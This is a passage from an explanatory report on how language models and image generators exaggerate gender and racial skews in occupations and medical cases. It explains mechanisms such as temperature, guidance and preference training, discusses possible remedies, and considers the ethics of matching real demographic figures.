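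Gadhia and colleagues asked each version for a story of up to 300 words about someone with a given job, who either had or hadn't been to university. They told the model to fill in missing details such as name, gender and ethnicity. With 15 jobs, two levels of education, four temperature settings and 20 repetitions, the four versions wrote 9,600 stories, or 160 per job from each version. Another language model, Flan-T5, then labelled each worker as male, female or of unstated gender.

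The researchers fitted a regression that estimates how much each stage changed the odds of a female character, meaning the number of women for every man. Compared with the base model, the odds were 2.31 times as high after supervised fine-tuning, 2.77 times after preference optimisation and 3.14 times after reinforcement learning. The table converts these factors into women's share of the characters, for jobs in which the base model makes 10, 50 or 80 per cent of them women:

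| Version | Odds compared with the base model (95% interval) | From 10% women | From 50% women | From 80% women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 2.31 (1.72–3.11) | 20 | 70 | 90 |
| Preference optimisation | 2.77 (1.65–4.65) | 24 | 73 | 92 |
| Reinforcement learning | 3.14 (2.14–4.62) | 26 | 76 | 93 |

All three post-trained versions clearly differ from the base model. The researchers also say that the odds rose at every stage. The estimates did rise each time, but the intervals overlap heavily, and the researchers don't report a test comparing one post-trained version with the next.

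The base model again received a different prompt. It continued a first-person description that ended with "The [job] is", while the others received an instruction to write the story, so much of the factor of 2.31 could come from the wording. The later versions had the same prompt as the fine-tuned one, but their additional increase is small and uncertain. The evidence that preference optimisation itself increases the number of women is therefore stronger for the first OLMo than for OLMo 3.

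Other choices mattered about as much as the training stage. A university education doubled the odds of getting a woman. Higher temperatures lowered those odds. By a rough calculation from the regression, they would be about 2.6 times as high at the lowest temperature in the study, 0.2, as at the highest, 1.0.

### More women, in much the same order

The model made women a larger share of most jobs than they are in the BLS figures for 2025, and the excess grew after post-training. The exceptions were the most male-dominated jobs. Across the four versions, the odds that a carpenter was a woman were less than a hundredth of the odds for an artist, and tripling odds that low still leaves almost all the carpenters men. Secretaries were at the other end, with odds eight times those for artists and more than a thousand times those for carpenters. The choice of job therefore affected the character's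 gender far more than any stage of post-training did.

Gadhia and colleagues conclude that the base model's stereotypes persist while women's share rises across jobs. Their plots of individual jobs support this, but their regression can't test it. The regression has one factor for each of the four versions of the model and one for each of the 15 jobs, so it ranks the jobs by women's share in the same order for every version. To capture a version that added women to nursing and men to carpentry, it would need a separate version factor for each job.

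The order also differs from the labour statistics in places. The model's gardeners were about as likely to be women as its artists were, but the researchers compare them with the BLS category for landscaping and groundskeeping workers, who are mostly men. The model may have used "gardener" to mean someone who tends flower beds rather than a member of a landscaping crew, in which case part of the excess of women comes from comparing different jobs.

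Post-training also changed what the model wrote when the prompt stated the person's gender. In a second set of 9,600 stories, the researchers measured how much the content varied among stories from the same prompt. The base model's stories about women varied more than its stories about men, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. After each stage of post-training, the stories about women varied less than those about men, by about half a standard deviation, mainly because the stories about men had become more varied. A model can therefore write more stories about women while describing women more uniformly than men. When the prompt did not state the gender, however, post-training produced no such gap.

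### Fifteen jobs, one classifier and a small model

Gadhia and colleagues chose their 15 jobs partly based on the base model's output. One of their three groups is jobs where most real workers are men but the base model produced mostly women. Including this group could inflate the average excess of women, although the base model also exceeded the BLS share in nearly all of the 84 jobs they chose from. The selection is less likely to explain the increase after the base stage, since it didn't depend on the later versions.

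Some of the official categories are loose matches. The baseline for teachers includes librarians, the one for engineers includes architects, and the one for entrepreneurs is "managers, all other". These choices affect the size of the excess over the workforce, but not the comparison between versions of the model, which doesn't use the BLS figures.

The classifier could affect both. When the researchers tested it on the stories with a stated gender, its label matched the prompt for 90.5 per cent, was "none" for 4.0 per cent and was the opposite gender for 5.5 per cent. Some of these mismatches may be stories in which the model ignored the prompt, rather than classifier errors. An error rate of 5.5 per cent is too small to turn an even split into 70 per cent women unless the errors are concentrated in one version's stories, and the paper gives only the overall rate. Nearly 16 per cent of the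 stories in this test were in the first person and had no gendered pronouns. If Flan-T5 guessed the gender from the job for these, the stories would look more stereotyped than they are.

Seven billion parameters is small for a current language model. The institute also makes a 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3, which Gadhia and colleagues didn't test. Chen and colleagues found an excess of women in much larger commercial models, so the skew toward women isn't limited to small models, but each training stage could have a different effect in larger ones. Both OLMo studies follow a single training run for each model, so they can't show how much the results would vary if the institute repeated the training.

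### Where did the extra women come from?

Female words outnumber male ones in OLMo 3's fine-tuning data by only 7.7 per cent, or about 52 to 48. Most of the 15 jobs have more male mentions than female ones, so copying those ratios should have led the model to put fewer women in its stories. Gadhia and colleagues conclude that neither pattern accounts for the increase in women after post-training.

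However, their audit may have examined the wrong half of the data. To find the gender associated with each job, they labelled only the users' requests. Supervised fine-tuning normally trains a model to produce the responses, and when a user asks for a story about an engineer, the engineer's gender may appear only in the answering model's response. The responses could therefore contain many female engineers even if the requests mention mostly male ones. The overall word count wouldn't necessarily reveal this, because it also includes words for other people, such as mothers, kings and customers.

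Many of those responses came from other language models. Interconnects' *Olmo 3*, a newsletter post announcing the release, describes the recipe as distilled from leading open and closed models, meaning OLMo 3 learned from their output. According to Ettinger and colleagues, the institute replaced responses by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with new ones from GPT-4.1. For one large part of the preference data, a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters wrote the better answers and one with 0.6 billion wrote the worse ones. If GPT-4.1 invents as many women as GPT-4o did in Chen and colleagues' study, OLMo 3 could have learned to do the same from GPT-4.1's responses. The preference data would have the same effect if the larger Qwen model wrote about more women than the smaller one. Neither team counted the male and female workers in these texts, although the data are public. Even if this explanation is right,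 it would not explain why the other models favour women.

The fine-tuned version also differs from the base model in more than the audited data. Ettinger and colleagues started this round of fine-tuning from a version that had already been fine-tuned on a different dataset to reason step by step. Besides web text, the base model's own training included instructions and worked reasoning in its later stages. That may help explain why the base OLMo 3 already produced too many women, while the first OLMo's base model produced too few. The two studies also used different prompts, which could have contributed to this difference.

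Chen and colleagues suggest that developers may deliberately increase women's share to correct old imbalances. The published sources of OLMo 3's fine-tuning data include several safety collections, but Ettinger and colleagues don't describe any of the sources as balancing the gender of characters. If OpenAI made such a correction in GPT-4.1, the correction could still have reached OLMo 3 indirectly.

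The share of women could also have risen without a surplus of women in the data, if later training made the model favour its likelier answers more strongly. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, asked the same four versions for arbitrary choices, such as a random butterfly, and found that the share of prompts with one dominant answer rose from 17.8 per cent in the base model to 51.5 per cent in the last version. In jobs where the base model already invents mostly women, this process would raise their share further. The larger share of women at low temperatures fits this explanation, because a low temperature also favours likelier answers. But the same process should raise the share of men in jobs where the base model invents mostly men, and a regression with one factor for all jobs can't show whether it did.

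## Why a model that fits its data can exaggerate it

A model can estimate every proportion in its training data correctly and still produce exaggerated output. It learns probabilities, but people want a single label, sentence or picture, and many ways of choosing one favour the majority. Training can add to the exaggeration by making the model rely too heavily on weak clues or by rewarding typical answers.

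### Choosing the likeliest label

Suppose a collection has 100 photographs of cooks, 70 women and 30 men, and a model can't determine the cook's gender in 40 per cent of each group. It labels the 60 clear photographs correctly, 42 as women and 18 as men. The other 40 show 28 women and 12 men, but the model can base its labels for these only on the fact that 70 per cent of cooks are women.

The most accurate choice is to call all 40 of them women. The model then reports 82 women, and 88 of its 100 labels are correct. If it guessed in proportion, calling each unclear cook a woman with a probability of 70 per cent, it would report about 70 women but get fewer labels right:

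60 + 40 × (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3) ≈ 83

Always choosing the likelier label is more accurate than guessing in proportion, but it exaggerates the skew, and all its errors fall on men. It misgenders 12 of the 30 men and none of the women, while guessing in proportion misgenders about eight men and eight women.

In the imSitu photographs, women made up 67 per cent of the cooks in the training data but 84 per cent in the model's predictions. Choosing the most likely label could explain the whole increase only if the model could not determine gender in about half of the photographs. That is a high proportion, so other causes may have contributed.

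In *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification*, Leino, Black and colleagues worked out how far the best possible classifier overpredicts the majority when the measurements for each group follow a bell curve. The answer depends on the majority's true share, p, and on D, the distance between the two groups' averages in standard deviations:

predicted share = 1 − (1 − p) × Φ(β + D/2) − p × Φ(β − D/2)

Here β = −ln(p / (1 − p)) / D, and Φ(z) is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If the true share is 70 per cent and the groups are three standard deviations apart, the classifier assigns the majority label to 71 per cent of cases. When they are one standard deviation apart, it assigns that label to 83 per cent, and at half a standard deviation, 96 per cent. With an even split, the formula gives no overprediction at any distance.

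The result was similar on a real diabetes dataset, where the larger class made up 66 per cent of the cases. A simple classifier overpredicted that class by 8 percentage points, close to the 9 that the formula gives. Leino and colleagues call this bias unavoidable, because any correction to the best classifier makes it less accurate.

However, the exaggeration is unavoidable only if each case needs a definite label. The model's probabilities for the 100 cooks add up to 70 women (42 + 40 × 0.7), so someone who wants the proportion of women in the collection can add up the probabilities instead of counting the labels.

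### Temperature and search

A language model that picks each word at random, according to its probabilities, preserves them on average. Lowering the temperature changes this. At temperature T, the program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If the model gives "she" a probability of 70 per cent and "he" 30 per cent, a temperature of 0.5 squares both:

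0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3²) ≈ 0.84

As the temperature approaches zero, the program always picks the most likely word, and the share of "she" approaches 100 per cent. An even split stays even at any temperature, but lowering the temperature increases a skew towards either gender. In this simple case, it therefore exaggerates existing skews without shifting every result towards the same gender.

A model that chooses a name is more complicated, because temperature acts on the individual names. Suppose that six female names have a probability of 10 per cent each and two male names have 20 per cent each, so women make up 60 per cent. At a temperature of 0.5, their share falls to 43 per cent:

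(6 × 0.1²) / (6 × 0.1² + 2 × 0.2²) ≈ 0.43

At a temperature near zero, every character would be a man. Temperature can therefore reverse a skew if the model spreads one gender's characters over more names than the other's. Lower temperatures raised women's share of the characters in OLMo 3's stories, possibly because the model concentrated its female characters on a few very common names.

Translation programs often use beam search, which builds several candidate sentences in parallel and keeps those with the highest overall probability. *First the Worst* (Saunders, Sallis and Byrne, 2021) cites earlier work by Roberts and colleagues, who found that beam search amplifies gender bias compared with random sampling. Saunders and colleagues tested translations from English into German, Spanish and Hebrew, where many job titles have masculine and feminine forms. A pronoun in the English sentence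 showed which form was right, but the top-ranked translation used the right gender only 60 per cent of the time in German and 48 per cent in Spanish and Hebrew. These figures measure accuracy, not amplification. A correct translation was often lower on the program's list, so the model could produce it but ranked it too low.

### Guidance in image generators

Most generators that turn noise into pictures, including Stable Diffusion, use classifier-free guidance to make the picture fit the prompt. At every step, the generator makes one prediction with the prompt and another with an empty prompt. The difference between them represents what the prompt contributes, and the program multiplies it by the guidance strength, w:

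guided prediction = unprompted + w × (prompted − unprompted)

A guidance strength of 1 leaves the prompted prediction unchanged, which is the same as using no guidance. Higher strengths make pictures match the prompt more closely, usually with better quality but less variety.

To see what this does to a skew, imagine a generator that can produce only two pictures, one of a woman and one of a man. The rule then becomes a calculation with the odds of women to men:

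guided odds = unprompted odds × (prompted odds / unprompted odds)^w

Suppose the unprompted pictures are split evenly between men and women, and the prompt "a nurse" gives 70 per cent women without guidance. The odds of a picture showing a woman are then 7 to 3. A guidance strength of 2 squares those odds to 49 to 9, or 84 per cent women, which is the same share that a temperature of 0.5 would give. A strength of 3 gives 93 per cent, and 7.5, the default for Stable Diffusion 1.5, gives 99.8 per cent.

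The unprompted pictures may have a skew of their own. The table shows the percentage of women that the toy generator produces at a strength of 2, for jobs with different shares of women before guidance:

| Women before guidance | After guidance, if 50% of unprompted pictures show women | After guidance, if 60% do |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6 | 4 |
| 50 | 50 | 40 |
| 60 | 69 | 60 |
| 80 | 94 | 91 |

When the unprompted pictures show men and women equally often, guidance exaggerates skews in both directions. When 60 per cent of them show women, guidance raises the share of women only in jobs where it is already above 60 per cent, and lowers it in jobs where it is below. At a guidance strength of 3, a job with 55 per cent women drops to 45 per cent, which reverses the skew. Overrepresenting women in unprompted pictures can therefore lead a generator to underrepresent them in prompted ones.

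Real generators follow this calculation only approximately. They apply guidance to noisy, half-formed pictures, and the finished pictures don't match the formula's target exactly. The toy model also treats all pictures of women as equally typical of nurses, whereas in a real generator some pictures of each gender fit the prompt better than others. At default guidance strength, real generators produce a mixture of men and women for many jobs where the toy model would predict almost all one gender.

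In *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in Stable Diffusion 1.5, Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.2, a 2025 generator from Black Forest Labs. They generated images of people in 33 jobs at five guidance strengths and labelled apparent gender with CLIP. When only the strength changed, women's share of the images for a job varied by an average of 15.9 percentage points in FLUX.2 and 9.9 points in Stable Diffusion 3.

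A further test compared low and high guidance strengths for 25 jobs covered by US labour statistics, using four prompt wordings for each. In FLUX.2, stronger guidance increased the share of the real majority gender in 96 per cent of the job–prompt combinations for jobs held mostly by men, but in only 40 per cent of those for jobs held mostly by women. In Stable Diffusion 3, the figures were 75 and 71 per cent. Where the majority's share grew, it grew more in jobs held mostly by men, by 18 percentage points compared with 13 in FLUX.2 and by 8 compared with 5 in Stable Diffusion 3.

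The toy model suggests why. The share of women that guidance left unchanged was about 61 per cent in Stable Diffusion 3 and 63 per cent in FLUX.2, as one would expect if the unprompted pictures leaned towards women. The researchers tested this explanation by moving the empty prompt towards "male". That share fell to 52 and 50 per cent, and the difference in amplification between male and female jobs almost disappeared in Stable Diffusion 3 and shrank by nearly half in FLUX.2. This is fairly strong evidence, because changing the supposed cause changed the effect. The same explanation may also account for why audits of older image generators found clear exaggeration in male-dominated jobs and a shift towards men elsewhere, although Kim and colleagues didn't test DALL-E 2 or the commercial systems.

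Guidance explains only part of the skew. Even after the researchers corrected the guidance, the jobs in Stable Diffusion 3 were on average 34 points from an even split. They also assumed that a generator without guidance matches its training data, but didn't check this for these models.

Two smaller experiments used generators whose training data were known. Kim and colleagues generated celebrity faces with a related method that uses a separate classifier for guidance. As they varied the strength of the guidance, the share of women changed by 39 percentage points among faces with blond hair and by 21 points among smiling faces. Roos and colleagues used a generator trained on a collection in which nearly all the young people were women and nearly all the old people were men. They found that stronger guidance strengthened the link between gender and age in the generated images.

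Roos and colleagues also added fresh noise at different points while a generator drew coloured digits. This increased the skew only when they added the noise midway through, presumably because that is when the digit's colour becomes fixed. They suggest that random noise is more likely to move a picture towards the majority colour than away from it, because most of the possible routes from noise to picture end in that colour.

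### Shortcuts and weak clues

Hall and colleagues studied amplification using a bias they controlled. They sorted photographs of objects into two arbitrary classes and inverted some of the images. In one experiment they inverted 20 per cent of class A and 80 per cent of class B. A model that classified images only by whether they were inverted would be right 80 per cent of the time. But it would put all the inverted images in class B, where only 80 per cent of them belong, and so exaggerate the association by 20 points.

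Their models did something like this early in training, because inversion was easier to recognise than the objects. Amplification was high at first, fell as the models learned to recognise the objects, and rose slightly near the end. The researchers also swapped the tasks, so that the models had to detect inversion and the objects were the misleading clue. In that case, early training reduced the bias. A model therefore exaggerates most when the clue is easier to recognise than the answer. If a keyboard is easier to recognise than a person's gender, we would expect the model to call too many people at keyboards men, as the COCO model did.

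Amplification was lowest in medium-sized models and higher in both smaller and larger ones. Hall and colleagues suspect that small models can learn only the easy clue, while large ones combine it with evidence about the object to become more confident. Beyond a certain amount, more training data reduced amplification, but models trained on very little data also amplified less, perhaps because they had not yet learned the association. Overconfidence was only weakly related to amplification. These results come from artificial groups, so they show what can happen but don't measure how much of the gender skew in COCO has this cause.

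Limited data can also cause exaggeration when no group is in the majority. Suppose a model scores each photograph, with positive totals meaning "woman" and negative ones "man". A man's photograph contains one strong clue worth −3 points and 12 weak clues worth 0.1 each, which are slightly more common in photographs of women. The total is −1.8, so the model correctly answers "man". If too little training data has led the model to value each weak clue at 0.3, the total becomes +0.6 and the model wrongly answers "woman". When most of the weak clues point towards women, the model makes few errors in the other direction to offset this one.

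Leino and colleagues found that stochastic gradient descent, the usual method for training such models, overvalues weak clues when data are scarce. One artificial dataset, split evenly between classes, had a strong clue for each class and 1,000 weak clues that nearly all pointed to the same class. The model overpredicted that class by 24 points. The bias shrank with more training data, and the best possible classifier would have had none, so this part of the exaggeration isn't needed for accuracy.

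Depth may affect amplification in image generators too. Hakemi, Hassan and colleagues (2025), in *Deeper Diffusion Models Amplify Bias*, trained generators on handwritten sixes and nines, without prompts. A shallow generator roughly matched the proportions in its data, while deeper ones produced too much of the more common digit. A shallow generator with about as many parameters as the deepest one showed little amplification, which suggests that the deeper generators' amplification came from their depth rather than their size.

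Hakemi and colleagues suggest that deeper generators blend more training examples into each picture, and the blend usually resembles the majority. As a rough illustration, suppose 70 per cent of the training examples are women and each new face takes the majority gender of three examples picked at random. Then 78 per cent of the new faces will be women. With five examples per face, 84 per cent will be. The team reports an amplification of 12.8 points on celebrity photographs, 58 per cent of which showed women. This is hard to reconcile with the results of Zhang and colleagues, whose generators were also trained on celebrities but changed the share of pictures with a clear-cut feature by less than one point on average. The two teams used different generators, and depth could explain some of the disagreement.

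*An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* (Subramonian, Bell and colleagues, 2024) gives a mathematical theory of the effects of model size and training time, but it defines amplification differently from this report. It compares the gap in error between two groups when one model learns from both with the gap when each group has its own model. If the separate models have errors of 10 and 12 per cent and the shared model has errors of 10 and 16 per cent, the gap grows from 2 points to 6, so the amplification is threefold.

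In their simplified models, this can happen even when both groups are the same size. Longer training tends to widen the gap if the model has more parameters than training examples, and to narrow it if the model has fewer. The theory supports Hall and colleagues' broader point that design choices matter. But it can't be used to predict how many women a generator will draw, because a model can be equally accurate for women and men and still get their proportions wrong.

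### Rewards for typical answers

Preference training can change the odds of a female character without any change in the job statistics a model has learned. A common form rewards the model for answers that people or another model rated highly, and penalises it for moving far from its earlier probabilities. In the ideal case, the balance between the two gives:

new odds = old odds × e^(r/β)

Here r is the extra reward for answers about women and β is the strength of the penalty. If r is the same for every job and large enough to double the odds, a job with 20 per cent women moves to 33 per cent and one with 70 per cent moves to 82 per cent. The OLMo models showed a similar uniform shift towards women after post-training.

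Exaggeration requires a reward for whatever was already likely. Suppose raters like familiar answers, so that a story about a female nurse gets a slightly higher reward than one about a male nurse, and a story about a male carpenter gets a slightly higher reward than one about a female carpenter. If r/β equals the logarithm of the old odds, the new odds are the old odds squared, and 70 per cent again becomes 84. With a very weak penalty, the model would almost always give the best-rewarded answer, even if its reward was only slightly higher.

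Sharpening would fit the results for the workers invented by GPT-4, DeepSeek and Mistral. Van der Linden and colleagues found in their ordinary regression that the slopes for these models were about twice what they would be if the models reflected the workforce exactly. We would see such slopes if each model had matched the workforce and then squared its odds. Van der Linden and colleagues used the default temperature, so the sharpening was probably already in the models' probabilities.

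The evidence that preference training caused the exaggeration is indirect. Vo and colleagues found that post-training made one answer dominate far more of OLMo 3's arbitrary choices, but their overall comparison also includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and their prompts asked for things like butterflies, not workers. In the first OLMo, preference training clearly increased women's share, but that is a shift rather than a loss of variety. Fitting van der Linden and colleagues' regression to each saved version of an OLMo model would be a better test, because it would show whether preference training made the curve steeper or only raised it.

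### Which causes can developers remove without retraining?

The table shows which cases each cause could explain. Several causes can operate at once, and no study of these cases has measured every cause's share of the exaggeration.

| Cause | Cases it could explain | Remedy without retraining | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the likeliest label | Activities in photographs; pronoun tests | Add up probabilities, or allow "unclear" | Fewer definite answers |
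| Low temperature or beam search | Repetitive text; translations | Sample at temperature 1, or choose from a longer list | More varied errors, or more computing |
| Guidance | Image generators | Reduce or correct the guidance | Weaker match to the prompt, or a search for each prompt |
| Weak clues | Recognition models | Delete weak features | Labelled data for the search; mixed results |
| Shortcuts learned in training | Keyboards and gender in COCO | Adjust the labels afterwards | The model still uses the shortcut |
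| Rewards for typical answers | Invented workers (unconfirmed) | Draw the gender in a separate program | Someone must choose the proportions |

The results for the smallest version of GPT-2 are consistent with this explanation. The model had no preference training, and Kirk and colleagues sampled from it at a temperature of 1, so neither cause of sharpening applied, and it roughly reproduced the gender split of most jobs. It is harder to tell whether the explanation applies to Stable Diffusion, because much of its apparent amplification came from a mismatch between captions and prompts.

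Choosing the most likely label is the easiest cause to remove when only the totals matter. If every photograph needs a label, a developer can force the totals to match the training data, which was the aim of the 2017 correction. In the example of the cooks, this makes about five more labels in every 100 wrong.

Deleting weak features can reduce exaggeration without this drawback. Leino and colleagues kept only the features with the most influence on a trained model's output and set the weights of the rest to zero. In a network that judged whether celebrities were "attractive", the excess of the more common label fell from 7.7 points to 0.2, and accuracy rose from 79.6 to 79.9 per cent. In a medical dataset on colon tissue, however, the excess fell only from 23.1 points to 22.6. None of these tests measured whether a model exaggerated gender skews among workers.

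Saunders and colleagues had a translation program generate versions with different grammatical genders and pick one that agreed with the English pronoun. With a longer list of candidates, the share of correctly gendered translations rose from 60 to 82 per cent in German, 48 to 64 in Spanish and 48 to 63 in Hebrew. A standard score for translation quality hardly changed. The method needs a second search and a tool that recognises grammatical gender in each language. If the English sentence doesn't specify the gender, it has to come from elsewhere, such as an earlier sentence or the user.

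The most obvious way to reduce exaggeration in image generators is to turn down guidance, which users can already do, but the pictures then fit their prompts less well. Kim and colleagues instead adjusted the empty prompt separately for each job until women's share was about the same at low and high guidance strengths. In FLUX.2 this cut the average variation from 15.9 points to 8.4, with almost no change in image quality or fit to the prompt. Finding the right adjustment takes many images. A quicker version needs only ten images for a new prompt, and achieved about 60 per cent of the full method's reduction in Stable Diffusion 3.

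The correction also helped generators that other researchers had retrained to show women and men more equally. In one retrained version of Stable Diffusion 1.5, women's share still varied by an average of 19 points as the guidance strength changed, and the correction halved that variation. Retraining at one guidance strength therefore doesn't ensure the same balance for users who choose another.

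A developer can also aim directly for an even gender split. *Training-Free Safe Text Embedding Guidance for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) reports a preliminary test of one such method on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Without it, the model drew nearly all nurses as women and about 98 per cent of farmers as men. The method adjusts the encoded prompt during image generation so that the prompt leans towards neither gender. The results were more balanced, but image quality fell as the adjustment became stronger.

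Language models whose probabilities are already too sharp have no equally simple fix. A temperature of 2 would bring 84 per cent back down to 70, but it would also flatten every other word choice, and the text would soon stop making sense. Picking the worker's gender at random in a separate program, as Grok 4 did, avoids this problem and takes almost no computing power, but whoever writes the program has to decide whether 20 per cent of the software developers should be women, as in the workforce, or half.

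## Whether exaggeration is the wrong, or reflection already is

If a developer adjusts a model so that women make up 16 per cent of the engineers in its output, as they do in the US workforce, the model no longer exaggerates the skew. Whether this also resolves the moral problem depends on why the exaggeration was wrong.

Some people object to exaggeration because it misrepresents the world, so they would accept a model that reproduced the real figure of 16 per cent. Others think the 16 per cent is a result of injustice, so a model that repeats it is already at fault. One can also care less about the percentage than about who is left out of the output, how the output portrays people and how it affects them.

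### The argument that only exaggeration is wrong

The case for condemning exaggeration but not reflection has three premises. First, if 97 per cent of the engineers a model generates are men, but only 84 per cent of real engineers are, the output gives a false impression of the profession. Second, the developer is responsible for that error, because the model introduced it. Third, people can agree that it is an error without agreeing on how many engineers should be women. Someone who wants equal numbers and someone who thinks the present split comes from free choices can both ask a model not to show a smaller share of women than the profession has.

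The economists Bordalo, Coffman and colleagues (2016), in *Stereotypes*, offer an account of stereotypes that fits the first premise. They treat a stereotype as an exaggeration of a true difference. People judge a group by the traits that set it apart from a comparison group, even if few of its members have those traits. In one version of their model, the share of a group that someone believes has a trait is:

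believed share = true share × (true share / share in the comparison group)^θ

The results are then rescaled so that the shares add up to 1. θ measures how strongly distinctive traits distort the belief, and at θ = 0 the belief is accurate.

One of their examples is the idea that people in Florida are old. In the 2010 census, about 17 per cent of Florida's residents were 65 or over, compared with 13 per cent of the US population. With θ at 1, the formula gives a believed share of 22 per cent, and with θ at 3, about 35 per cent. The belief has a "kernel of truth", because old people are more common in Florida than elsewhere, but most Floridians aren't old. (Guidance in the toy image generator follows the same formula. The unprompted pictures are the comparison group, and a guidance strength of 2 corresponds to θ = 1.)

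Bordalo and colleagues tested the idea by showing people a group of everyday objects next to a comparison group. When they changed only the comparison group, so that one type of object became distinctive of the first group, people estimated that the first group contained more of that type. People also exaggerated the real differences between Democrats and Republicans, especially on the most distinctive positions. In the earlier research they review on race and gender, many studies found roughly accurate beliefs, while others found that people exaggerated or underestimated the differences. A model that strongly exaggerates gender skews may therefore show users a cruder stereotype than many of them hold.

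The account explains how beliefs become inaccurate, not whether holding them wrongs anybody. But it separates the true part of a stereotype from the part people add, so a critic can object to the addition and accept the rest.

It also shows that distance from an even split can be a poor measure of stereotyping. If someone thinks that 22 per cent of Floridians are old, their estimate is too high but closer to 50 per cent than the true share, so subtracting the true skew from the estimated one would show a reduction in bias. The same would happen in the few jobs where GPT-4 may exaggerate an unusually large Black share, because the exaggeration brings the share closer to half. This matters less for gender, because women are almost half of the workforce.

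### Patients invented by GPT-4

Accuracy matters most where people rely on the output to learn facts. In *Assessing the potential of GPT-4 to perpetuate racial and gender biases*, Zack, Lehman and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 for short patient descriptions like those medical students learn from. They covered 18 conditions, submitting ten prompts 100 times each, and compared the patients' race and gender with published US figures.

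Of 1,000 patients with sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, that GPT-4 described, 966 were Black and 810 were Black women. Black people and women do have a higher risk of sarcoidosis, so GPT-4 exaggerated a real difference. Rheumatoid arthritis and multiple sclerosis are also more common in women, and women made up 97 and 96 per cent, respectively, of the patients whose gender GPT-4 stated.

Matching the real figures seems right here. Doctors use a patient's background as evidence, and Zack and colleagues warn that such cases could lead them to overestimate the risk for Black women and underestimate it for everyone else. Suppose half of the people with a disease are Black, but 97 per cent of the patients in a model's cases are. A student who reads 100 cases would see about three patients who aren't Black instead of 50, and may later fail to consider the disease in such patients.

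Ignoring the real figures would be a mistake too. When told to avoid bias, GPT-4 produced too many women and Black patients for every disease, regardless of prevalence. Telling it to consider prevalence made little difference.

The case also suggests that accuracy can be valuable even when the facts result partly from injustice. The 18 conditions included tuberculosis and HIV, which have real or perceived links to where people live and how poor they are, but a doctor still needs to know who has them.

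But an objection to inaccuracy applies to all inaccuracies, not only exaggeration. COVID-19 and colon cancer are about equally common in men and women, yet GPT-4 favoured men for both, which is a shift rather than an exaggeration. *Generative pre-trained transformer reinforces historical gender bias in diagnosing women’s cardiovascular symptoms* (2025) reports that 90 per cent of GPT-4's heart failure patients were men, when the real figure is about 50. There was hardly any real skew to exaggerate, but the error could do as much damage as the one for sarcoidosis.

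Even in medicine, the right mix of patients in a set of teaching cases depends on what the cases are for. Students learning how common a disease is in each group should see realistic proportions. A teacher who wants them to recognise sarcoidosis in White patients might reasonably include more of those patients than a clinic would see, just as pilots practise engine failures in a simulator far more often than they face them in the air.

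### Is a picture of one engineer false?

It is hard to find anything false in a picture of one male engineer, because a single picture doesn't indicate how many engineers are men. The same is true of a description of one Black woman with sarcoidosis. A person who asks for an example may want a typical case, and a model that provides one has arguably done what they asked.

In *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models*, Docking, Li and colleagues (2026) suggest that models may produce prototypes rather than representative samples. They repeated the medical test on o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. For the median condition, the Black share of patients was 44 percentage points too high for o3-mini and 31 points too high for DeepSeek-R1, compared with 15 for GPT-4 in the earlier study. The researchers also read DeepSeek-R1's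 reasoning for 20 of the cases and found phrases such as "more prevalent in" but no figures. Twenty cases are too few to establish that the models produce prototypes.

If a model describes a typical patient in response to each of 1,000 requests, every description can be reasonable while the set as a whole is badly misleading. The best reply to the objection is therefore that a developer is responsible for the whole set. This reply works well when somebody uses the whole set, such as a medical school, a designer who generates hundreds of fictional customers, or a company that trains another model on the output.

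The reply is weaker when 100 people each ask for one picture of an engineer, because none of them sees the other 99. A generator that reflected the workforce would show a woman to about 16 of them, while Stable Diffusion would show a woman to three or four. Nobody learns anything false from a single picture, but women appear about three-quarters less often than they would if the generator reflected the workforce, so the complaint is about fair shares rather than truth. People who disagree about social ideals may well disagree about whether women are owed a share of generated pictures, so the argument loses the neutrality that made it attractive.

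The premise about responsibility is also doubtful. About two-thirds of Stable Diffusion's apparent amplification disappeared when Seshadri and colleagues compared its images with better-matched training images. If developers were responsible only for what the model adds, they would answer for the remaining third, even though users would see the same pictures. Developers also choose the training data, so even an inherited skew is partly their decision.

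People also disagree about which demographic figures a model should match, since worldwide and American ones differ. When a model labels photographs, correcting an exaggerated total can cause it to misgender more people.

### Passing injustice on

An argument against reflection needs different premises: that the present distribution of jobs results partly from unfair treatment, that a system that reproduces this distribution helps to keep it going, and that it is wrong to prolong the effects of injustice when one could avoid doing so without undue burden.

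These premises are most plausible for systems that make decisions about people. *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning*, by Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, begins with the algorithm that set exam grades in England in 2020, when the pandemic prevented exams. It adjusted students' grades to fit their school's past results, so an excellent student at a school with a weak record could get a lower grade than she deserved. This disproportionately harmed poorer students and those from ethnic minorities. The algorithm reproduced the historical distribution, as its designers intended. Raising the grades to teachers' predictions fixed this fault but not the inequalities that had held some schools back.

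Wachter and colleagues call a fairness measure "bias preserving" if a perfect classifier, one that reproduces every label in its data, would always satisfy it, and "bias transforming" if such a classifier might not.

Suppose a firm hired 40 of 100 male applicants and only 20 of 100 equally qualified women. A perfect classifier trained on those decisions would pick the same 40 men and 20 women. It would make no errors for either group, so it would satisfy any measure that compares error rates. It would fail demographic parity, a bias-transforming measure that requires the firm to hire the same percentage of each group. Wachter and colleagues classify 13 of the 20 measures in a 2018 review as bias preserving.

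Bias amplification, though not among the 20, is bias preserving by the same test, because a model that reproduces its labels exactly has an amplification of zero. The measure can detect whether a model treats women worse than the firm did, but not whether the firm treated them unfairly.

"Bias Preservation in Machine Learning" is mainly concerned with EU non-discrimination law, which it interprets as aiming to change the conditions that disadvantage some groups, not only to apply the same rules to everyone. It argues that an organisation that relies on bias-preserving fairness measures in a field with a history of discrimination may have to justify the resulting disparity in court. The paper also concedes that its moral argument assumes that some existing inequality is a problem, so a reader who rejects that assumption can reject the conclusion.

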